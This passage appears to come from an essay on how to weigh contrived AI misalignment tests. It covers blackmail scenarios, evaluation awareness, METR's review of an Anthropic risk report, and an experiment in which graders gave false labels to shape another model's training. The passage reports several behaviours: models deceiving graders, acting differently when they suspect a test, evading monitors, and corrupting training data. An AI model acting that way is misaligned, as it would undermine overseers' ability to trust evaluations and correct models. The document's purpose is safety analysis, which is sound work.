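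**More capable models may need weaker cues.** The evidence for this is mixed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses catastrophic risks from the company's models, lists sudden changes in capabilities and propensities with scale as a limitation of its argument. But newer Claude models stopped blackmailing anyone in the scenario where Opus 4 often did, so training can reduce misbehavior even as models become more capable. Greater capability clearly does increase how far a model gets once it starts. A weaker model in AISI's test might have tried the same shortcut and failed to reach anyone's real systems.

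As people install more tools that act, and approve fewer actions one by one, the same mistake can do more damage. This is a good reason to update h for ordinary contexts as well as the rare one. If the agents in the invented example gained access to live databases and the average wrongful deletion cost $1,000 instead of $100, the ordinary fault would then cost $10 million a day, more than the sabotage.

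### Reasons to discount it

A contrived scenario usually requires several features that may never occur together in real use. If three features each appear in 1% of sessions and are independent, all three appear together in one session in a million. But real features are seldom independent. Codex's line about constraints appears exactly when the agent can't ask for approval, so multiplying their separate frequencies would greatly underestimate how often they occur together. Other features, such as a destructive shortcut and read-only access, can't occur together. Estimating how common a combination is therefore requires records of which settings appear in the same session.

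Jones and colleagues add that searching for inputs that produce a behaviour can turn up cases too rare to arise in practice, and can also miss real failures by looking in the wrong place. A contrived test that finds nothing therefore deserves some of the same suspicion as one that finds blackmail. Some triggers that seem contrived are also common in ordinary use, such as unexpected tool failures, which Williams and colleagues say often lead to misalignment.

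Safeguards can lower h a great deal, but two together rarely work as well as their separate success rates suggest, because reviewers tend to wrongly approve the same commands. In Anthropic's trial of permission prompts, for example, testers approved nearly everything that auto mode had let through. Monitoring may also become less effective if the trends that AISI reports continue.

The effect of evaluation awareness is harder to allow for. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of test runs and suspects it is being tested in 40% of all runs. If suspicion prevented all misbehaviour, the rate without suspicion would be 3/60, or 5%, a modest correction. If the model suspected a test in 95% of runs, the rate without suspicion could be as high as 3/5, or 60%. As suspicion becomes nearly universal, a low rate in testing places almost no limit on how often the model misbehaves when it does not suspect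 a test.

Suspecting a test could also make a model behave worse, because damage in a simulation hurts nobody. The four break-ins that Anthropic describes are consistent with this, since the models' instructions said they were in a simulation. If suspicion does make models behave worse, a test would overstate the usual rate of bad behavior, but a model that mistook real work for a test would be dangerous. Until developers report whether suspicion makes a model behave better or worse, as cheema asks Anthropic to do, readers can't tell whether to adjust a measured rate up or down.

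### How METR weighed Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's August 2026 report combined evidence like this into a judgement about the risk of catastrophic harm from a model with powerful access inside an organisation. Such a model might, for example, alter the results of safety research. Anthropic rated this risk as low, up from very low in February, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted.

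Anthropic's argument has a structure similar to the sum above. It treats three kinds of misalignment separately: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear across most contexts, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. For each, it assesses how likely the misalignment is, how much harm would follow, and whether safeguards would prevent that harm.

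A contrived test is most relevant to misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. Anthropic's case against this kind of misalignment is weaker than its case against pervasive misalignment, because testers can more easily miss something that happens rarely. It relies partly on a judgement that current models couldn't carry out every step needed to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also argues that a misaligned model would probably try more than once, that some attempts would happen where monitors could see them, and that staff would catch at least one and respond.

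Repeated attempts make detection more likely if they are independent. A monitor that catches 30% of attempts would catch at least one of ten 97% of the time. But if the model has found a method that the monitor can't recognize, ten attempts are no easier to catch than one. Catching a later attempt also helps less when the first success can't be undone.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this case for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but more because the models' capabilities were limited than because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the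 public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

When a risk estimate is the product of several terms, it is reasonable to agree that the risk is low while doubting most of the argument for that conclusion. If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan, the product is small even if the chance of misalignment is quite uncertain. But an estimate that is low for this reason has to be checked again for every more capable model.

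The doubts about detection matter because much of Anthropic's case depends on not having seen severe misalignment. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a severe hidden fault. A clean test result lowers that to about 1% if testing would find such a fault 90% of the time, but only to about 7% if testing would find it 30% of the time.

METR's review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. By contrast, METR's (2026) March review of an earlier report about sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 also used the model's system card, outside research and METR's own measurements. Anthropic published its assessment of the AISI incident three days after the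 October review, so the reviewers could not have taken it from the August report.

### Questions to ask of a contrived result

The table applies some useful questions to an experiment by Lynch and colleagues, in which models graded other models' refusals. Many Claude graders gave false labels when honest ones would help train the other models to stop refusing.

| Question | Answer for the grading test |
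| --- | --- |
| Which features does the behaviour depend on? | A sentence about how developers would use the labels, a vague definition, and no option to decline |
| How often do those features occur together in real use? | Unknown to outsiders. AI companies could search their own labelling prompts |
| What happens in a plainer version of the task? | Claude Mythos Preview gave far fewer false labels without the sentence |
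| Could someone spread the context, by design or by accident? | Yes. A company could put such a sentence in a standard template |
| What could the model reach, and what would stop it? | It could corrupt training data. Spot checks by people might catch this, but a second grader from the same family might share the bias |
| How bad is one case, and do cases add up? | One false label does almost nothing. Thousands that lean the same way could change how the next model behaves |
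| Did the model suspect a test, and how did that change its behaviour? | Some graders reasoned about the labels' effect on training, which suggests they took it seriously, but this doesn't show what they would do in a real labelling job |
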